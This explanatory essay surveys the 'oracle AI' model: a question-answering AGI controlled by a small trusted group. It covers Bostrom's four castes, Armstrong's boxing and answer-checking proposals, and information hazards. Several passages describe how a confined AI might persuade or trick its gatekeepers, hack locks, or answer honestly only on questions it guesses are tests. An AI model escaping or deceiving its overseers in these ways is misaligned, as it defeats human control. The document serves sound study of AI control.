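# The oracle model of AGI: an advisor to scientists and heads of state under the control of a trusted few

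## What an oracle AI is

An oracle is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that only answers questions, so it affects the world only through what people do with its answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong. Since at least 2005, people who worry about very capable machines have returned to the idea as a way to use such a machine without letting it act on its own. In one version, only a few people may ask it questions, chiefly scientists and heads of state.

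### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work, though researchers disagree on the exact wording. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with a well-educated adult, using the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people, and score them from 0 to 100%, where 100% counts as AGI. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI more loosely as a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes both definitions, partly because human cognition is not very general, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

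The dispute matters less for oracles than it might seem, because most of the argument about them concerns a machine whose advice its users could not have worked out for themselves. Such a machine would have to do more than match an educated adult. It would be closer to superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, which is what the early writers on oracles usually had in mind.

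An agent is an AI system that takes actions of its own in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot that only recommends a flight is not an agent, but the same model becomes one if a user gives it a web browser and a credit card and tells it to book the flight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, likewise distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to.

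Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define the opposite, misalignment, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They add that the intentions may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. An AI system could therefore be perfectly aligned with five people and no one else.

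### Oracle, genie, sovereign, tool

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts strong AI systems into four "castes". *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives the definitions of three, with page references. Suppose a health minister has each kind of system in turn and wants to use it to stop a fast-moving epidemic.

An oracle only answers questions, so the minister would have to ask it which measures would end the epidemic soonest, and at what cost. The oracle might return a vaccine design and a list of the districts to vaccinate first. People would then have to judge whether the design is any good, run the trials, build the factory and persuade the public to get vaccinated. Narrower oracles are possible too. *From Superinelligence* [sic], a page of study notes on the book, lists oracles for a single domain such as mathematics,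 oracles that give only a yes, a no or a probability, and oracles that withhold an answer when they predict that it would lead to disaster. With a yes-or-no oracle, the minister's scientists would have to design the vaccine themselves and then ask whether it would work.

A genie takes a command, carries it out and waits for the next one. Told to stop the epidemic, it would order the materials, run the laboratories and direct the vaccination teams itself. It could also satisfy the literal command by killing everyone who might be infected, so Bostrom would like a genie to work out and obey its user's intentions, not the exact words. A genie might also describe its plan before acting, or work in stages and let people review each one. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, covers much the same kind of system and adds that each order should be one the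 system can fulfil with a bounded amount of effort and resources.

A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be far in the future. If its standing objective were public health, it would detect the epidemic without being told, perhaps before the ministry did, act against it, and then move on to its next priority. Grace points out that, despite the name, a sovereign doesn't have to be enormously powerful. An AI system that worked in an office and had no aim of taking over the world would also be a sovereign.

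The remaining kind is the tool, which Bostrom defines as "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour" (quoted by a reader in *Superintelligence 16*, the reading group's discussion the following week). The minister's tool would resemble the software that epidemiologists already use. They enter an infection rate and some candidate measures, and the program computes a curve for each, but nothing in it aims at ending the epidemic. Two well-known proposals roughly fit this definition. Holden Karnofsky's tool AI would compute and display options and leave people to act on them. The Scientist AI proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would explain and predict but have no goals in the world.

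The four kinds are less distinct than their names suggest. Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be either a tool or a goal-directed agent whose only available action is to answer. Grace tried to place the kinds on two scales, one for how goal-directed a system is and one for how much say humans continue to have in what it does. Tools ended up in two places, and oracles were either a kind of tool or a kind of heavily constrained genie. One member of the reading group wanted to drop the scheme altogether, arguing that real systems will vary in many ways at once and that nobody should discuss the safety of each kind in isolation.

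The four types also differ little in what they could eventually bring about, since each could more or less imitate the others. If a minister did everything an oracle advised, the oracle would be close to a genie acting through the civil service. An oracle's advantage is that people can consider its advice before anyone acts on it, and that advantage depends on how well they do so.

The term "oracle" describes what a system is allowed to do, not how capable it is, so an AGI can be an oracle. By Bostrom's account, even a pocket calculator is an oracle, and it is superintelligent within arithmetic. But anyone able to build an oracle that answered well on every subject could probably also build a generally capable AI of some other kind.

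### Why researchers took up the oracle

The oracle model was originally attractive because answering questions looked easier to specify than doing good. In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (2005) compared two possible instructions for a superintelligence. The first was to remake the world in line with humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The second was to print, on ten pages, the most accurate answer it could find within five seconds using certain circuits and sources of information. Bostrom thought the second would be easier to write down, provided that someone could find safe rules against crude failures such as a machine that turns the universe into computing hardware. It also seemed better to him to hear a superintelligence's advice about what would happen if people did various things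 than to launch a world-transforming AI at once and hope. But he would not call the oracle his preferred option, and said he had no settled opinion.

In *Thinking inside the box*, published in *Minds and Machines*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracle AI, a machine that acts in the world only by answering questions. They saw no strong reason to treat human-level intelligence as an upper limit. A system well above that level would have great power to direct the future according to its goals, and those goals might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved "considerably harder than expected", so they considered the narrower case of an oracle. They critically reviewed various methods researchers had proposed for confining such a machine and checking its answers.

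"Thinking Inside the Box: Controlling and Using an Oracle AI" concludes that this limited form of AI "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but remains potentially dangerous. The LessWrong wiki calls this conclusion cautious and reports it as the view that oracles are probably safer than free AGIs, which is slightly stronger than the "might" in the paper's abstract.

Stuart Armstrong went further in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper he wrote alone. He called oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", although he granted in the same abstract that they are "not particularly safe". His main argument was that libertarians, communists, Kantians, religious groups and neo-Nazis would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, so they could never agree on what a safe one was. They would all, however, define a safe oracle as an AI that stays in its box and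 answers questions accurately. Armstrong then made a rough estimate of difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that fully describes a thing. Fully describing a group's values and desires would take a long program. A safe oracle doesn't need that description, so by this measure a safe general AI is "many orders of magnitude harder" to make. He asked readers not to take the measure too literally.

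A short description of an oracle in English may not translate into a short description in code. Armstrong himself ran into this difficulty a few pages later, when he tried to define "staying in the box" with a rule that would let waste heat out but not a laser beam. The argument supports only the modest point that an oracle's builders can leave some very large disputes about values out of the machine.

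An oracle does not end quarrels over values. Armstrong said, colloquially, that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant to a safe oracle. That is true of how one builds it, but the two men would ask it very different questions, and Armstrong did allow that owners could put an oracle to selfish or destructive use.

### Only answers, and only for a few

In the picture of an oracle for a chosen few, the machine only answers questions, and only a few people may ask them. Those people, the controlling group, decide which questions go to the oracle and who sees the answers. The claim about the machine and the claim about who may use it are separate, but easy to confuse.

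Whether an AI is an oracle and whether a trusted few control it are separate questions. A company could put an oracle on the public internet, and a ministry could keep an agent to itself. Each question also needs its own evidence. Proof that a machine can only print text does not show that its users are wise, and even excellent oversight by a committee does not turn an agent into an oracle.

In a 2005 message, Bostrom replied to Michael Wilson, another contributor to the list, who thought an oracle much easier to build than the rival designs then under discussion but objected to wide access. Wilson took Bostrom to be proposing an oracle open to everyone, or at least publicly known and available to experts. He called this "hopelessly naive" because some fool would soon ask it how to build an AI to serve his personal goals. Wilson thought the risk would go down if sufficiently moral and cautious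 researchers built an oracle and used it in secret.

Bostrom answered that who decides on the questions is a separate problem, with several possible solutions, and is not peculiar to oracles. Whoever controls the first AGI, whether a research institute, the Pentagon or the United Nations, still has to choose what sort of AGI to build. He said that those who could ask would be "in a very powerful position", and he thought it obvious that someone would have to limit the right to ask, if only to keep a terrorist from finding out the best way to destroy the world. He neither defended the open oracle that Wilson had attributed to him nor proposed a particular group of askers.

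That power is one reason the oracle's safety ranking is less certain than it looks. *From Superinelligence* notes that an oracle, a genie and a sovereign could each give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. But an operator can no longer hijack a sovereign once it is running, and the sovereign's designers might build in precautions against foolish use. An oracle gives only limited protection against a foolish operator. *Superintelligence 15* also lists dependence on a single human among the factors that upset the obvious ranking.

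Crossing the two claims gives four combinations.

| | Only a few may use it | Open to all |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine only answers** | Proposed: the secret oracle of Wilson's message, in the hands of cautious researchers | Real, roughly: a public chatbot that replies in text |
| **The machine acts** | Real: an unreleased agent that a developer runs inside its own laboratory | Real: OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent |

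An advisor to scientists and heads of state belongs in the top left-hand cell. The public chatbot fits its own cell only loosely, because it mostly, but not only, answers questions, and its maker can turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software. Many developers have done this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a sharp rise in the deployment of agents during 2025, and counts OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. It also describes developers who increasingly use AI inside their own companies to oversee other AI, so much that the human operators may struggle to verify the oversight. Restricting a system to a few people therefore does not ensure that they control it.

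"Few" is also a matter of degree. Wilson's complaint covered both an oracle open to everyone and one available to experts, who could number in the thousands. People who have the right to ask questions also don't always control the answers. A head of state might be allowed to ask any question and still have no say in who else reads the reply.

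## The picture of AGI as an advisor to scientists and heads of state

In this picture, one laboratory builds an AGI, keeps it in a guarded building and lets a small group of people ask it questions. Everyone else benefits indirectly, through new medicines, new technologies and governments that make fewer mistakes. No single text seems to describe the whole arrangement, so any complete version is a reconstruction from parts that various people stated between the 1960s and the 2010s. Some of the most detailed accounts come from people who opposed the idea or had abandoned it.

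### From a question to its consequences

The machine would run on computers inside the laboratory, with no outgoing connection to the internet. Someone would type in a question and read the reply on a screen. The laboratory's leaders, and perhaps a few government officials, would probably control it. They would let leading scientists from a handful of fields use it, along with some heads of state or their envoys. The scientists might ask about diseases, batteries or fusion reactors, and the heads of state about wars, trade and epidemics.

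The machine would have no robots, no money and no authority over anyone. Scientists, companies and governments would decide whether to take its advice, and would carry it out by ordinary means. The public would benefit without using the machine, much as hospital patients benefit from drugs that chemists develop by using X-ray equipment to work out the shapes of proteins.

Suppose a lung specialist asks the AGI which protein a drug should block to slow pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and which experiment would most quickly show if the answer is wrong. The controlling group checks her question before anyone types it in. It also reads the answer before she does, in case it contains an information hazard, which is true information that does harm when it spreads. For example, detailed knowledge of how to protect a lung might help someone else damage one.

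The specialist then receives the name of a protein, the reasons for choosing it and a list of likely side effects. She blocks the protein in lung cells in a dish, and later in mice. If the scarring slows, a company searches for a compound that blocks the protein safely in people, tests it on a few dozen volunteers and then runs larger trials. A regulator reviews the results. Years after the original question, a patient takes a pill and may never learn that an AI suggested the target. By then it hardly matters whether the patient trusts the oracle, because the trials provide separate evidence about the drug. A wrong answer would most likely have failed at one of these stages, wasting time and money.

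Suppose a president asks an oracle whether to accept a treaty that caps the number of missiles on both sides. A yes or no would be of little use. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) held that oracles can suggest options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. For the treaty, the options might be to sign, to refuse, or to sign only if the other side accepts inspections. For each, the oracle would estimate how likely the other side is to cheat and how long the cheating would go unnoticed.

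The president and two or three advisers read the answer and decide to insist on inspections. Negotiators resume talks, the other side agrees, and the legislature votes on the revised treaty. The legislators probably vote without having seen the answer, since the president can hardly publish an estimate of how long a rival could cheat undetected. If the treaty then holds for ten years, nobody can be sure that the inspections were the reason. The public may get a decade of peace, but it has to trust the president's account of why the country signed.

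Secrecy is therefore a bigger problem in the treaty case, because the president has no experiments to publish. The lung specialist can publish hers even if the oracle stays hidden, and other laboratories can repeat them.

### Who described it, and when

In 1964, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, read the full paper after only ever seeing people cite that paragraph. Good evidently imagined people taking the machine's advice, at least on how to control it. But in that paragraph he doesn't limit the machine to giving advice or specify who would ask for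 it.

In his 2005 exchange with Bostrom, Wilson favored a secret oracle. His idea came closer because it covered both the machine and its users, but those users were all researchers, and politicians had no role.

Other people in those years expected one machine to dominate but did not want it as an advisor. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. In a passage quoted in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), he predicted that the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans would have, at least in potential, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The important question for him was how much of that power a "Friendly" AI, meaning a broadly benevolent one, would choose to use. Such a machine is much closer to Bostrom's sovereign than to his oracle.

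In 2019, Drexler took nearly the opposite position. He wrote about superintelligent oracles in the plural and expected AI to develop as a wide range of services, with agents as just one class of product. He kept the idea of a machine that gives advice but dropped the assumption that there would be only one, which leaves less reason to expect a single group to control such machines.

Also in 2019, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave what may be the purest short statement of the idea of building an AGI and then asking it what to do. At a public event that spring, the journalist Connie Loizos asked him how OpenAI would make money. According to a report by Brian Merchant, published by the AI Now Institute, Altman replied that OpenAI had no idea. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, "we will ask it to figure out a way" to earn them a return.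 Altman was speaking first-hand about his own company's plans, and the machine he described answers questions as an oracle does. But the people asking are a company's managers, and he did not commit OpenAI to limiting the machine to a few users or to building one that could only answer questions.

A Fortune feature described a corporate version of the same idea. In its example, an AGI helps a company choose a location by looking into suppliers, transport, land prices, wages and tax incentives. It recommends a site and explains its reasoning in a report within minutes, while a human task force would need weeks or months. If the managers agree, the AGI immediately produces the work orders. These are still only text, but employees are supposed to obey them, so the managers' consent is all that separates the advice from the action.

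Accounts written in hindsight give more detail about who was supposed to have AGI. In November 2023, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, described the view he had held in 2019, which he said many others working on AGI safety had shared. He thought developers should remove most of the risk from AGI before using it "in basically any circumstances". He argued for pure scientific research and opposed all commercial use. In 2020, he told Altman in front of colleagues that releasing a product was a terrible idea. Achiam (2023) also recalled wanting the public to have a real say in how people would use and govern AGI, but admitted that he had never worked out how to reconcile this with the fact that only a few people understood the technology.

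Achiam had changed his mind by the time he wrote this, and believed that OpenAI's public releases had taught people a great deal about safety. He was writing a week after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, in a thread that defended Altman's record, and he disclosed a financial interest in the company. None of this makes his memory of 2019 wrong, and the view he describes is an unflattering one for a person in his position to have held. But his account supports only half of the picture, because he recalled a long period of closed research and did not mention a machine that only answers questions or any visiting heads of state.

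OpenAI has given a similar account of its past. In a 2025 document, *How we think about safety and alignment*, it wrote that it used to see AGI as "a discontinuous moment", when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It said this was why it had held back GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" about the GPT-2 launch and said the new document subtly favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI now sells access to its models, so it has an obvious interest in presenting its earlier caution as the result of a mistaken theory of progress. Its description of what it once believed is useful but should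 not be the only source.

The politicians in this picture come mostly from its opponents. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo describes a small group of decision-makers who build AGI in secret and bring in the US president as "a fellow conspirator so to speak" to help with security. Kokotajlo doesn't describe the president consulting the AGI, and the AI systems hold "all sorts of permissions", so they are not oracles. O'Sullivan's essay in the magazine Noema, *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), more broadly attacks technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it. This is a hostile summary of the claim about a trusted few, and it has little to do with whether the AGI only answers questions.

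The full picture combines ideas that were circulating among people who expected AGI. The idea of an oracle came mostly from philosophers and hobbyists, the idea of a closed laboratory from people inside the companies, and the idea of an AGI that advises heads of state from a critic.

### Why it seemed plausible before chatbots

The arrangement makes most sense to someone who expects AGI to arrive suddenly, in one laboratory, with few useful products before it. Many people who thought about the subject expected something like this.

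The expectation of a sudden event goes back to Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". If each round took days rather than years, the first laboratory to reach the threshold would leave every other far behind, even if its initial lead was short. Whoever ran that laboratory could become a singleton, a single decision-maker with no effective rival. No one would have to exclude the rest of the world, since only that laboratory would have such a machine.

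In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge built on Good's argument in an essay that popularized the word "singularity" for the moment when technological progress becomes too fast to follow. He wrote that humans might go extinct if they could neither prevent the event nor confine it. The astronomer Martin Rees was skeptical, and placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Burden et al. think this skepticism was reasonable at the time, because the early arguments had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. Good's argument describes the direction of progress but doesn't establish how fast it would be, and the case for a single laboratory depends almost entirely on that speed.

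The AI systems of the 2010s also made it easy to imagine a sudden jump to AGI. The famous ones played Atari games, beat a world champion at Go and won at the video game Dota 2. These results were impressive but had hardly any commercial use. Language models had practical uses, but developers often trained each one for a single task, such as judging whether a review was positive, and it did badly at anything else. An observer in 2016 could reasonably think that AI would go on solving toy problems until a laboratory found a method that worked for everything.

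On that view, a laboratory would have nothing general to sell before AGI and could survive until then on grants and patient investors. Afterwards, its owners could ask the machine how to make money, as Altman proposed to do. The laboratory would have no paying customers who expected access to the latest model, and the public could not resent losing a service it had never used. But the laboratory would also be unable to learn from weaker versions of the machine in ordinary use. Much would therefore depend on the caution of the people in control, so it seemed important that they be few and well chosen.

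### How late 2026 compares

The commercial part of the expectation failed most clearly. In an early 2023 interview, *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Altman said the responsible course was to release AI gradually and let people and institutions get used to it, rather than "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day. By September 2026, more than a billion people used AI, and Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* discussed whether having a billion users might be a disadvantage for OpenAI.

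AGI also had no obvious moment of arrival. *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) discusses Achiam's belief that society may already have entered an era of AGI without fully recognizing it. Achiam, who in 2019 had wanted AGI to stay in the laboratory until it was safe, was by then OpenAI's chief futurist. If he is right, most of the world was using AGI before anyone had agreed that it existed, and no trusted group had the chance to form and take control of it first.

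Scientists can now use the same public chatbots as everyone else, whereas under the old oracle model they would have had to apply for access. Answers alone may speed up their work less than that model implies, because if AI makes the early stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking can become the bottleneck.

An oracle could give the lung specialist the name of a protein in a few minutes, but the work with cells, mice and patients would still take years. If she already had thirty promising proteins and the staff to test four, a thirty-first would be little help. She would need an oracle good enough to tell her which four to test.

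AI systems also now do more than advise. Altman described 2025 as the year agents arrived that could do "real cognitive work", such as writing computer code. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites in October 2026. It also covers a lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who said the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. Ball said people accept this future because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject it. He is only one executive describing a whole industry, but the future he describes is far from the old picture, in which the president hears the advice and then decides.

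Part of that picture is still accurate. The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, and for a while only their own staff can use them. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview from October, covers experiments inside OpenAI that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also covers sandboxing, or running a model in a sealed environment, which Altman regards as an unsolved problem for superhuman models. The people with early access to such systems are mostly engineers and researchers at the company that built them, and they use the systems to do work as well as to answer questions.

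A government could also recreate the single laboratory on purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the United States takes an extreme degree of control over the development and use of the most advanced AI. It cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The laboratory would be alone because a state had put it in charge, not because it had outrun the others as in the older picture, and the head of state would therefore have a much stronger claim to direct access to the system.

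The gradual progress of recent years has not ruled out a sudden jump later. thezvi argues that several OpenAI models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, already felt like breaks with what came before, and that the most important breaks probably lie ahead, possibly at the point where existing safety methods stop working. jefftk cites a November 2026 estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027. It would presumably start with an unreleased model inside one company, where a few dozen people might know about it. Their position would be much like the one Wilson described in 2005, except that their machine would probably be an agent and a billion people would already be using its predecessors.

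## The argument that a few trusted people could control it

Nobody seems to have published the whole case for a closed oracle as a single argument. The reconstruction below joins claims that different people made for different purposes, and hardly any of them would have accepted all five premises.

1. The machine only answers questions, so any harm it does has to pass through a person.
2. The people who ask can judge the answers, and they remain in charge of what happens next.
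3. It is possible to choose a trustworthy group, and that group can keep the machine to itself.
4. The group will not misuse the machine.
5. Wide access would be more dangerous.

The conclusion is that a few trusted people should control the machine and that nobody else should use it directly.

Premises 1 to 4, if true, show only that a closed oracle would be safe. Premise 5 gives a reason to close it. It also supports a weaker version of the argument, in which someone who doubts that the group will always behave well can still prefer it to the public if the public would do more harm. This version depends on which of the two risks is larger.

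### A machine that can only answer

The best reason for premise 1 is that a confined machine cannot carry out its plans unless people act on them. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggested that the machine might be kept inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, in a concrete bunker, perhaps with explosives that a human gatekeeper could set off. He preferred crude precautions to clever ones because an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break down a wall without limbs. With the physical routes closed, the machine could get out only by persuading or tricking people, and Armstrong considered limiting it to those methods "a definite achievement".

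He accepted the premise only in this limited sense, and denied that a superintelligent machine would be safe "merely because it is boxed". In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, Yudkowsky reports that newcomers to the subject usually opened with a simpler version, that an AI wouldn't need any goals at all if it just answered questions. He replied that a machine needs goals even to decide how to look for an answer.

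Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, support the premise on different grounds. Their Scientist AI would pursue no goals, and they hold that understanding is "intrinsically safer than acting". Armstrong relied on confinement, which doesn't stop the machine from trying to persuade people to release it. A machine with no goals would have no reason to try. If the proposal works, it solves this problem by changing the design of the machine itself, so a builder who only disconnects an ordinary AI from the internet gets none of the benefit.

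Premise 2 is that people can tell good answers from bad ones. Bostrom relied on it in 2005 when he preferred to hear a superintelligence's advice first, since advice is of little use to someone who cannot judge it. The strongest support for the premise comes from a test that Armstrong proposed. The users would ask only questions that they could answer themselves, given enough time. After the oracle had replied, they would pick perhaps a thousand of its answers at random and check each one exhaustively. They would wait until then to pick because an oracle that could guess which questions were tests might answer only those honestly.

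Suppose a laboratory asks 100,000 such questions, checks 1,000 of the answers at random and finds them all correct. If 0.3% of all the answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the answers are wrong. This is impressive for a few months' work, and a sample of the same size would be enough for a million questions. But 0.3% of 100,000 is 300 answers, and if the oracle told a single dangerous lie, there would be only a 1% chance that the sample included it.

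Armstrong also suggested putting the same question to several different oracles that could not communicate. They could all give the true answer without coordinating, but a lie would work only if they all happened to choose the same one.

These checks suit some users much better than others. A chemist can verify a thousand predicted melting points, but a president who asks how a rival would respond to a blockade has no comparable set of solved cases and can't run the blockade twice. Armstrong, who supplied the best support for premise 2, didn't fully accept it because he thought checks of this kind were "probably too uncertain to rely on".

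### A group that can keep the machine and not abuse it

The first argument for premise 3 is that a small group is easier to secure than a large one. Investigators can spend months checking the background, debts and friendships of ten candidates, but they cannot do this for a million. A small group is also easier to house in one guarded building, and fewer people know enough to give the secret away.

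Governments have kept technical secrets for many years at a time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method of encryption that later protected much of the internet's traffic. Britain did not acknowledge his work until 1997, but three American academics had found and announced the same method in 1977, so GCHQ was the only one to know it for about four years.

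Wilson's secret oracle depended on premise 3. Nate Soares partly supports this premise in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, his notes on a 2023 essay by Altman. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He approved of developers who would say openly "we are now doing our AGI research behind closed doors" because they did not expect the public to use it wisely. He would also accept people secretly building defensive technology to buy time, ideally under a state, which he called at least semi-legitimate. Premise 3 requires more than this, because a laboratory that moves its research behind closed doors may not be able to keep it there for decades.

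Recent plans for a government project treat a group's trustworthiness as a matter of its rules as well as the careful choice of its members. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends, among other measures, board-approved limits on the authority of AI systems that do research, and stricter oversight as those systems speed the research up, rather than relying on the good character of the staff.

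Few people openly defend premise 4. Wilson needed it, because a secret oracle in the hands of researchers who abused it would have been no better than a public one. Most people who want restricted access assume the premise or never say who would hold the machine. Perhaps the best reason to believe it is that a few people already control something comparably dangerous. Several heads of state can order a nuclear attack, and none has done so since 1945. But each of them has faced rivals who could strike back, and the only group with an AGI would have no such rivals.

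Soares writes that he is against "a small cabal of humans" having direct personal control over the world, even though he wants AGI research to be closed. On his last day at OpenAI in 2026, Achiam told colleagues that the power concentrated there would be "like the power of a state" and should be accountable to the people it governs. thezvi reprints the full message in *AI #179 Part 2*.

### Why wide access might be worse

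Premise 5 has many more supporters. Wilson, who feared what some fool might ask, was an early one. Soares expects early AGIs to be capable of gaining a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world, so he compares equal access to "a nuclear bomb in every household". He would share the benefits widely from the start, and would want everyone to have similar access to the technology itself once the most dangerous period had passed.

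OpenAI has taken both sides of this question. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* quotes an early interview in which Altman said the organization's AI would be open source and usable by everyone, which he preferred to a single entity "a million times more powerful than any human". In 2019, however, OpenAI held back GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in a statement that thezvi quotes. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, later told *The Verge* of the openness policy, "Flat out, we were wrong," and added that if AGI was going to be unbelievably potent, it made no sense to open-source it. Boucher objected in *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI* that if AGI is too dangerous for ordinary people, that is also a strong reason to keep it away from for-profit companies. Premise 5 could therefore be true even if nobody is fit to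 control the AGI.

By 2026 the dispute was mostly about open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and remove its safety restrictions. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that nobody could consistently take AGI seriously and favor open source. thezvi called this an overstatement, since a person can support open models up to some level of capability and oppose them beyond it. But he also argued for restricting dangerous models, because if everyone has access to them, governments will have to watch everyone, leaving people less free than the restriction would.

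Someone can object to publishing an oracle's weights and still accept letting the public question it. A company can run the oracle on its own computers, refuse some questions and close the accounts of people who keep asking them. Sutskever's argument applies to publishing the weights, and OpenAI was already selling access to its models when he made it. Soares objects to sharing access at all in the short term, which comes closer to supporting premise 5.

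### Information hazards

None of these people was talking specifically about an oracle, which gives its users only information. The problem of false answers belongs under premise 2. If the answers are true, the danger of letting more people ask is what Bostrom called information hazards.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, when the information may do harm or help someone do it. He deliberately excluded false information. He also excluded orders, such as a dictator shouting "Invade that country!" He sorted the hazards in two ways, by how the information travels and by the kind of harm that results.

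A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. This is the easiest kind of hazard to guard against, because an oracle's operator can list the forbidden details and block them.

An idea hazard is an idea that is dangerous even without details. A well-prepared team may need only the thought of building a bomb from nuclear fission, and sometimes learning that someone else has succeeded is enough. A closed oracle would create an idea hazard as soon as rivals heard about it, because they would then know that AGI was possible. The group in premise 3 would therefore have to conceal the machine's existence as well as its answers.

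With an attention hazard, the facts may all be public already. Someone who wants to do great harm has to search through a huge number of possible methods, most of which would fail, and anyone who points out the few promising ones saves that person the search. Bostrom observed in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were in the public domain, while machines for making DNA were getting better and easier to obtain. A malicious amateur lacked the judgment to choose among methods and the know-how to carry one out. An oracle that answered well on every subject could provide both, and a filter that blocked only secret data would let both through.

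This is the best support for premise 5. It explains why a public oracle could be dangerous even if every sentence it printed were already in a library. It also explains why the danger grows with the number of users, since only a few people want to do this kind of harm and wider access is more likely to reach one of them.

Other hazards on the list also threaten the trusted few. An enemy hazard is information that makes an adversary stronger. In Bostrom's example, a country invents a weapon, spies copy the design, and the country's own soldiers face it in the next war. He suggested that a country might be unable to keep its weapons secret long enough to stay more than about one generation ahead of its rivals. In that case, faster research would bring both sides more destructive weapons sooner without lengthening the country's lead. A head of state who asked a closed oracle for new weapons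 would run this risk even if no member of the public had ever used the machine.

A development hazard is harm that comes from progress itself, even when no one has a particular enemy in mind. Many of the physicists whose work led to the atomic bomb had entered the field for the joy of discovery, and the bombs killed perhaps 200,000 people. A few scientists with an oracle might make discoveries faster than all physicists did in the 1930s. Restricting access to the oracle would reduce this hazard only if people then asked fewer questions, or more careful ones.

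Bostrom also described systems that do harm while working as their builders intended, such as a government database that collects information about citizens. He wrote that even if the government that builds it deserves trust, later governments will inherit it. An oracle would also pass to successors, so premise 4 would have to hold for people nobody has chosen yet.

Premise 5 depends heavily on this paper, but Bostrom did not recommend secrecy in it. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, because ignorance has dangers too. He warned that rules restricting information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials whose power comes from access to secrets. "Secrecy breeds corruption," Bostrom added. He ended with two opposed policies, one more willing to hold back dangerous fields of research and the other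 committed to free inquiry, and did not choose between them. He also said he would not try to determine how common or serious the hazards were, so the paper describes how wide access could do harm without estimating how much.

### Which premises need an oracle

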